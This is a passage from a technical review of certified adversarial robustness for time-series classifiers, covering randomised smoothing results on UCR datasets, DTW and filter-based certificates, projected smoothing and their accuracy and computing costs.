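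Dong and colleagues present the rising radius and falling accuracy as a general trade-off and don't compare the accuracy with this baseline. The comparison is standard. UCR publishes a "default rate" for the datasets in its archive, the error rate from always guessing the most probable class.

The averaging method makes the problem harder to see. Many evaluations count a misclassified input as having a radius of zero. Under that rule, the average at $\sigma = 1.6$ couldn't exceed 54.8% of 3.94, or 2.16. The published figure is 3.228, so the averages must either leave out the misclassified series or count the radius of their wrong label. Even under the stricter rule, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 2.11 on this dataset, so the average radius should be reported with the accuracy and a baseline.

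The contrast with CricketX shows that how much noise a classifier can tolerate depends on the data. On that dataset, which has twelve classes, InceptionTime still labelled 78.5% of the series correctly at $\sigma = 1.6$. Evidently, the differences between gestures remain detectable under strong noise, but even moderate noise hides the details that distinguish the chlorine readings.

### The smoothed networks under attack

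Dong and colleagues also attacked the networks trained with $\sigma = 0.4$, using PGD with an ℓ2 limit of $\varepsilon$, and obtained the following success rates.

| Dataset | Defence | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.75$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | None | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChlorineConcentration | Plain smoothing | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
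| ChlorineConcentration | Deep ensemble | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| ChlorineConcentration | Isolated-step masks | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| ChlorineConcentration | Segment masks | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| CricketX | None | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CricketX | Plain smoothing | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| CricketX | Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| CricketX | Isolated-step masks | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
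| CricketX | Segment masks | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

On ChlorineConcentration, the masks cut the attack's success rate from 0.98 to 0.24 at the smallest limit, but the networks under attack were right on only 57% to 62% of unattacked series, depending on the architecture and the ensemble. The success rate must leave out series that the network already got wrong, since those alone would exceed 24%. If it is a share of the correctly labelled series, the network with isolated-step masks was right on about 44% of all series under this attack, and the one with plain smoothing on about 27%. Always guessing the largest class would be right on 53.6% under any attack. At a limit of 1.0, the two networks were right on about 9% and 2%.

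The evidence for smoothing is much stronger on CricketX. If InceptionTime's accuracy applies, plain smoothing classified about 73% of series correctly at a limit of 0.25 and 57% at 1.0. Assuming a clean accuracy near 82%, the undefended network would have classified only about 27% correctly at 1.0. Both kinds of mask lowered the success rate slightly at the smallest limit. At the three larger limits, the isolated-step masks did about as well as plain smoothing and the segment masks did worse. The deep ensemble did best at every limit.

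Dong and colleagues name PGD and its limits, but they don't state the number of iterations, how many noise draws went into each gradient, or whether the attacker targeted the vote or the bare network. An attack that averaged over more draws might have succeeded more often against every smoothed version, but averaging wouldn't have helped against the undefended network, which has no noise. The improvement from smoothing may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

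This gap in the description matters less than it would for an ordinary noise defence, because the certificates limit what any attack can do. On ChlorineConcentration, a stronger attack could still change the predictions for more series, but only with perturbations outside their certified radii. These radii averaged 0.53 for InceptionTime with isolated-step masks and 0.24 with plain smoothing.

The table can't show how much of the improvement came from the vote, because only the smoothed networks were trained with noise. In Olivier and Raj's speech experiments, training with noise gave much of the protection and the vote added very little. Attacking a noise-trained network on series without added noise would separate the two effects on the UCR datasets, but Dong and colleagues don't report that test.

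### Certified classifiers for time series since 2024

Certified ℓ2 results for time series classifiers are still rare, and no later study appears to have repeated Dong and colleagues' comparison on the UCR archive. The closest recent example is a thesis, *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which applies Cohen and colleagues' procedure to a classifier that identifies gases from their spectra. A spectrum is a one-dimensional curve like a time series, but its values are ordered by wavelength rather than time.

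*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) had already used smoothing against ℓ2 perturbations, but for forecasts, so its guarantee concerns the distribution of predicted values. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies anomaly detectors and measures perturbations with a distance that allows for stretching in time.

*Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (Franco, Kempkes and colleagues, 2024) certifies a time series classifier using a quantum algorithm that needs far fewer samples. The method first converts each series into a bag of words, which records as bits which short patterns occur in the series. The noise flips some of these bits, so the certificate covers changes to the encoded patterns and gives no ℓ2 radius for the original readings.

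## Which attacks the guarantee covers, and what it costs

The same certified radius covers a larger relative change in some series than in others. A normalised series with 166 time steps has an ℓ2 norm of $\sqrt{166}$, or about 12.9. The radius of 0.51 from the earlier example is about 4% of that norm, or 0.04 per step if the change is spread evenly. Attacks on the UCR archive commonly allow a change of 0.1 per step, which can add up to a norm of 1.29, about two and a half times the radius.

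Attacks on a few time steps are easier to cover. The same radius protects against a change of 0.1 at any 26 of the 166 steps, or a change of 0.5 at a single step. An attack beyond the radius may still fail, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. For an attack with a norm of 1.29, the original label would get less than 3% of the votes in the worst possible network.

### The guarantee per time step

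A radius $R$ spread evenly over $T$ time steps allows a change of $R/\sqrt{T}$ at each step. With $R = 0.51$, that is 0.10 for a series of 24 steps, 0.04 for 166 steps, 0.02 for 500 steps, and 0.005 for 9,000 steps, the length of a 30-second heartbeat recording with 300 readings per second.

This comparison holds the radius fixed, but longer series can sometimes tolerate more noise. Doubling a sensor's sampling rate multiplies the ℓ2 distance between two smooth curves by $\sqrt{2}$. The defender can then raise $\sigma$ by the same factor without making the classes harder to tell apart, and the guarantee per step stays the same.

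The next table converts the average radii that Dong and colleagues reported for InceptionTime with plain smoothing into changes per time step.

| Dataset | Time steps | Norm of ±0.1 at every step | Change per step covered, $\sigma = 0.4$ | Change per step covered, $\sigma = 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticControl | 60 | 0.77 | 0.116 | 0.153 |
| CBF | 128 | 1.13 | 0.087 | 0.181 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | 1.29 | 0.019 | 0.251 |
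| CricketX | 300 | 1.73 | 0.047 | 0.120 |
| CricketY | 300 | 1.73 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| CricketZ | 300 | 1.73 | 0.048 | 0.114 |

At $\sigma = 0.4$, the average radius reaches the usual limit of 0.1 only on the shortest series. At $\sigma = 1.6$, it does so on five of the six datasets, although the network for ChlorineConcentration gives nearly the same output for every input. The stronger noise lowers accuracy on CricketX by about five percentage points. A guarantee against the usual attacks is therefore possible for the average series in some datasets, but many individual series will have smaller radii.

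### Delays and close neighbours

The ℓ2 distance compares readings taken at the same time step, so a short delay counts as a large change. The difference between a wave of frequency $\nu$ and the same wave delayed by $d$ steps is another wave, with $2\sin(\pi\nu d)$ times the amplitude. In a series of 166 steps, delaying a normalised wave that repeats every 50 steps by one step produces a change with a norm of about 1.6, three times the radius above. A recording that starts one reading late would produce this change by accident, and nobody looking at the curve would notice it. Convolutional networks are often robust to short delays because their weights slide along the series, but an ℓ2 certificate of this size can't guarantee this robustness.

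Series from different classes can also be too close together for large certified radii. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found series from different classes of ChlorineConcentration within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. If a smoothed classifier labels two such series correctly, their certified regions can't overlap, because a series in the overlap would need both labels, so the two radii can add up to at most 0.3. If Belkhouja and Doppa measured distance on the same scale, no choice of network or number of copies could give both series a radius of 0.51.

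They also argue that perturbations bounded in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm can change a series' true class and so mislead a network during adversarial training. In their experiments, adversarial training with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner lowered accuracy on clean series. Training on their own attack raised one network's accuracy on SyntheticControl from 90% to 97%.

### A certificate for statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa's attack measures similarity by summary statistics. It may change a series as long as each chosen statistic $S_i$, such as the mean, standard deviation or skewness, stays within a limit:

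$$|S_i(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - S_i(x)| \leq \epsilon_i.$$

The certificate for classifiers compares two sets of noisy copies, usually 5,000 per set. The noise has mean 0 in one set and mean $\mu$ in the other. If both sets give the same majority label, a version of the Rényi bound gives a limit $\delta$ on how far the mean may move. On WISDM, a dataset of human movements, about 28% of the test series had a limit of at least 1.

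The theorem covers less than Belkhouja and Doppa claim. It concerns noise with a shifted mean, which is equivalent to adding a constant to every reading in a channel. They conclude that the label is safe for any series whose mean lies within $\delta$ of the original's. But every normalised series has mean 0, so if they were right, certifying one would require the classifier to give them all the same label. Also requiring similar standard deviations wouldn't help, since normalisation makes those equal too.

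The published formula also appears to be wrong. It divides by the sum of the entries of the noise's covariance matrix, but the Rényi divergence between two such distributions depends on the inverse of that matrix. For independent noise with variance 0.1, the published limit is ten times too large. The 28% figure is therefore hard to interpret.

### Other transformations and sets of labels

Smoothing can address delays if the defender randomises the delay. Suppose that each copy of a series gets a random delay with a standard deviation of 3 steps, and 90% of the copies receive the same label. If two successive delays are equivalent to one longer delay, Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the length of the delay, and the certified radius is $3 \times 1.28$, or about 3.8 steps. In practice, two successive delays are only approximately equivalent to one longer delay, because a delay pushes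 some readings out of the window and brings in others. The certificate covers only delays.

In *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification*, Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2024) generalised randomised smoothing to arbitrary transformations and combined it with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. A conformal predictor scores how well each label fits a series. The defender scores the correct labels of some series that the network never trained on, and finds a threshold that 90% of those scores reach. For a new series, the predictor returns every label whose score reaches the threshold, so the set contains the correct label about 90% of the time.

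The 90% figure holds only if the new series is statistically interchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold. As *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out, noise or an attack easily breaks this condition. Smoothing helps because it limits how far a perturbation of a given size can lower a score. With $\sigma = 0.4$, a smoothed score of 0.5 can't drop below 0.31 under a perturbation of norm 0.2. A defender who lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.31 keeps the 90% figure under any such attack, but the prediction sets grow and may become too large to be useful.

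Franco and colleagues tested their method on a time series classifier for cars and report that it was consistently more robust to perturbations than standard conformal prediction. Their perturbations imitate changes that occur in real use, so the results are better evidence about sensor faults and new operating conditions than about deliberate attacks.

### Certificates under dynamic time warping

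Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a standard way to compare series that run at slightly different speeds. It pairs each reading in one series with one or more readings in the other, keeping both in order, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(x, x') = \min_{\pi} \Big(\sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} (x_i - x'_j)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A pairing $\pi$ starts with the first reading of both series, ends with the last of both and never moves backwards. In an illustration in *Fortifying Time Series*, a small shift raises the ℓ2 distance from 0.2 to 1.4 but leaves the DTW distance at 0.2. But comparing all pairings is slow. In *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) note that the computation needed for a related distance grows with $T^2$, which is a burden when training repeats it.

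*Fortifying Time Series* certifies anomaly detectors, which flag unusual windows in a stream, and leaves classification to future work. Its detector adds noise to 1,000 copies of a window and compares the median anomaly score with a threshold. This gives an ℓ2 radius $R$, which the method converts to a DTW radius.

The conversion draws an envelope around the window, from the lowest to the highest reading within $w$ steps of each point. DTW can absorb changes inside the envelope. Let the slack $\Delta_i$ be the larger distance from reading $i$ to the edges of the envelope, $D = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$ the total slack and $M$ the largest single one. The published DTW radius is zero if $R \leq D$, and otherwise

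$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + R^2 - D^2} - M.$$

The proof of this formula wrongly assumes that an attacker who leaves the envelope gets furthest by leaving it at a single time step. Spreading the excess across time steps in proportion to the slack takes the attacker further in ℓ2 for the same total distance outside the envelope. By the triangle inequality, the proof supports only $e = R - D$. With two time steps, a slack of 1 at each and $R = 2$, the published radius is 0.73 and the corrected one is 0.59. With 50 steps, a slack of 0.1 at each and $R = 1$, the radii are 0.61 and 0.29. The published radii may still hold, since the envelope underestimates the DTW distance, but they lack a proof.

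Either version works only for nearly flat windows. With the paper's main settings ($\sigma = 0.5$, 1,000 copies and windows of 50 readings), $R$ can't exceed 1.23, so the typical slack in a single channel has to stay below about 0.17. On a 166-step series with $R = 0.51$, the wave that repeats every 50 steps would not qualify even if DTW could shift readings by only one step, because its total slack is at least 1.6, the norm of a one-step delay. This kind of smoothing would therefore give most heartbeat or gesture classifiers a DTW radius of zero.

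Across eight datasets and three detectors, between 11% and 99.9% of windows had a radius above zero, and the average radius was between 0.011 and 0.351. Some published maximum radii exceed 2.3, nearly twice the largest radius possible with 1,000 copies, so the experiments may not have used the stated settings. The detector with a guarantee on 99.9% of windows was practically useless. Its F1-score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), was 0.003.

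The method looked better under an actual DTW attack. On the UCR-1 dataset, the attack reduced the undefended detector's F1-score from 0.682 to 0.084. A detector with an ordinary ℓ2 certificate scored 0.761, and one with a DTW certificate scored 0.948. But converting a radius doesn't change the detector's decisions, so the improvement more likely comes from using the median and a denoising step than from DTW itself.

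### Filtering before the vote

Filtering can extend an ordinary ℓ2 guarantee to much larger perturbations, as long as they are high-frequency. Zhang and colleagues' radio study also combines a filter with randomised smoothing. The derivation below applies Cohen and colleagues' theorem to the simplest case.

Let $P$ be an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every Fourier component above its cutoff and leaves the others unchanged. The defender filters the series first, then adds noise and takes the vote:

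$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(Px + n) = c\big],$$

where $\mathbb{P}$ stands for probability. Since the filter is linear, an attacked series becomes $P(x + r) = Px + Pr$. The voting classifier therefore sees a perturbation of $Pr$, and its label can't change if

$$\lVert Pr \rVert_2 < R.$$

This condition doesn't limit the part of $r$ above the cutoff, so the guarantee holds however large that part is. For example, a perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 at every step doesn't change the label.

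The filter also helps against less extreme attacks. A perturbation of ±0.1 with random signs on 166 steps has a norm of 1.29, outside a radius of 0.51. If the filter removes all waves with periods shorter than 16 steps, about an eighth of the squared norm remains, so the norm falls to about 0.46, which is inside the radius.

An attacker who knows the filter can still use slow perturbations. After filtering, a square wave of ±0.1 that repeats every 40 steps keeps 81% of its squared norm, which leaves a norm of about 1.16. Against slow changes, the limit stays close to 0.04 per step. Combining noise with filtering is therefore most useful when the defender can choose a low cutoff without removing the differences between the classes. The radius has to be calculated from votes on filtered series.

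The filter has to come before normalisation. If the software normalises the series first, a large fast perturbation raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the slow part of the series along with everything else, and the derivation fails.

The guarantee's condition is the same whether an ideal filter is applied before or after the noise, because the low-frequency part of the perturbation is mixed with noise of the same strength in both cases. Filtering afterwards also removes the noise above the cutoff, which should make the noisy copies easier to classify.

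A Gaussian filter $H$ weakens fast waves without removing them. If it is applied before the noise is added, the guarantee holds when $\lVert Hr \rVert_2 < R$. With a width of $s = 1$, a perturbation that alternates at every step can then be about 70 times larger than without the filter. If the filter is applied after the noise is added, it weakens noise and perturbation equally at each frequency and adds nothing to the guarantee.

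### Projected randomised smoothing

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) proved a guarantee of the same form for image classifiers. They keep only the principal components of an image, the directions in which the training images vary most, and add noise to these components. The guarantee covers every perturbation $r$ with $\lVert U^\top r \rVert_2 \leq R$, where the columns of $U$ are the components they keep.

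The work uses a fixed projection to address the failure of an earlier defence that kept only an image's strongest cosine coefficients. That defence chose the coefficients separately for each image, so an attacker could influence which ones it kept. A fixed projection prevents this because it doesn't depend on the image.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, keeping 450 of 3,072 components gave an accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. The radii within the projected space were similar to those from ordinary smoothing, but the median volume of the certified region grew by a factor of about $10^{1202}$. Volume grows so fast with radius in 3,072 dimensions that an ordinary ball would gain as much from a radius about 2.5 times as large.

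Attackers can exploit the discarded components. Pfrommer and colleagues restricted PGD to components that together held only 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10, and the attack still fooled an undefended network. It needed a perturbation limit about four times as large as ordinary PGD to succeed about as often, but people could still recognise the images easily.

For time series, principal components could be a better choice than a low-pass filter. When a signal's statistics don't change over time, its principal components closely resemble sine waves. Keeping only the top components preserves the strongest waves, whatever their frequency, so it would keep a strong, rapid engine vibration that a low-pass filter removes. However, it could also discard a weak component that distinguishes two classes, because it doesn't use the class labels.

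### When simplifying the data helps the attacker

A projection doesn't automatically make a network harder to attack. In *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, Alemany and Pissinou tested common ways of simplifying time series before training. They used motion and vital-sign recordings from one person during twelve activities, a small LSTM network and a Carlini–Wagner attack with an ℓ∞ limit.

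The table gives accuracy on clean data, the perturbation limit at which the attack reached 30% success, and the change in robustness at a limit of 0.8 compared with the untransformed data.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Limit for 30% success | Robustness at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.93% | 0.51 | – |
| Principal components, 18 of 22 | 98.80% | 0.76 | −43.90% |
| Principal components, 11 of 22 | 96.71% | 0.40 | +24.39% |
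| Principal components, 6 of 22 | 95.00% | 0.34 | −60.98% |
| Selecting 9 features by importance | 96.11% | 0.13 | −31.71% |
| Selecting 11 features by variance | 91.32% | 0.15 | −65.85% |
| Candlesticks | 92.78% | 0.11 | −60.98% |
| Exponential moving average | 96.48% | 0.51 | −7.32% |

The exponential moving average, a low-pass filter used here with a window of 20 readings, gave no protection. Candlesticks, which reduce each stretch of readings to four summary values, made the network much easier to attack.

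Alemany and Pissinou explain the results by the data's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of values needed to describe the data, which they estimate at 9 to 11. Keeping more components than that gives the attacker extra directions for moving an input out of the region the network learned, while keeping fewer loses information about the classes. Keeping 11 components, which matches the estimate, worked best at a limit of 0.8.

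The table only partly supports this. Eleven components did worse than no transformation by the 30% measure, while eighteen did best by that measure but much worse at 0.8. The study also covers only one person and one small network, and gives no error margins. It is also unclear whether the attacker changed the original readings or the transformed values. If the attacker changed the transformed values, the moving average could not have removed any of the perturbation.

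### Accuracy, computing time and delay

Noise reduces accuracy most where classes differ in fine detail. If two classes each consist of a single curve, and the curves are 0.3 apart in ℓ2, then with $\sigma = 0.4$ even the best possible classifier labels only 65% of noisy copies correctly. A vote over many copies would still find the right label, with a certified radius of 0.15. But a real network has to learn the boundary from noisy examples, which is hard because on a 166-step series the noise is about seventeen times as large as the difference between the curves.

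A filter lowers accuracy in a similar way. If an engine fault shows up only as a weak, rapid vibration, a classifier with a guarantee against all fast changes can't detect it.

Voting also takes a thousand runs of the network per decision instead of one. This is less of a burden for time series than for photographs, because a thousand copies of a 166-step series contain about as many numbers as one medium-sized colour image, and a graphics processor can classify them together. The five masks that Dong and colleagues use raise the number to 5,000 runs per decision. A deep ensemble of five networks needs just as many, so the masks save computing time only in training.

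In live monitoring, the amount of computation depends on how often the system classifies the signal. At 1,000 runs per classification, a heartbeat monitor that takes 300 readings per second would need 300,000 runs per second to classify a new window after every reading, but only 1,000 to classify one window per second.

The small chance that a certificate is wrong also adds up when decisions are frequent. At one decision per second and an error probability of 0.001, up to 86 certificates a day could be invalid. Lowering this to one a day reduces the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify only from $2.46\sigma$ to $2.28\sigma$.

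Filtering needs little computation but can delay the result. A Gaussian filter averages over later readings as well as earlier ones, and with a width of $s = 5$ it needs about 15 later readings. The wait is a twentieth of a second in the heartbeat monitor and 15 hours in an electricity series with hourly readings. A filter that uses only past readings avoids this wait, but the features of the curve appear later in its output.
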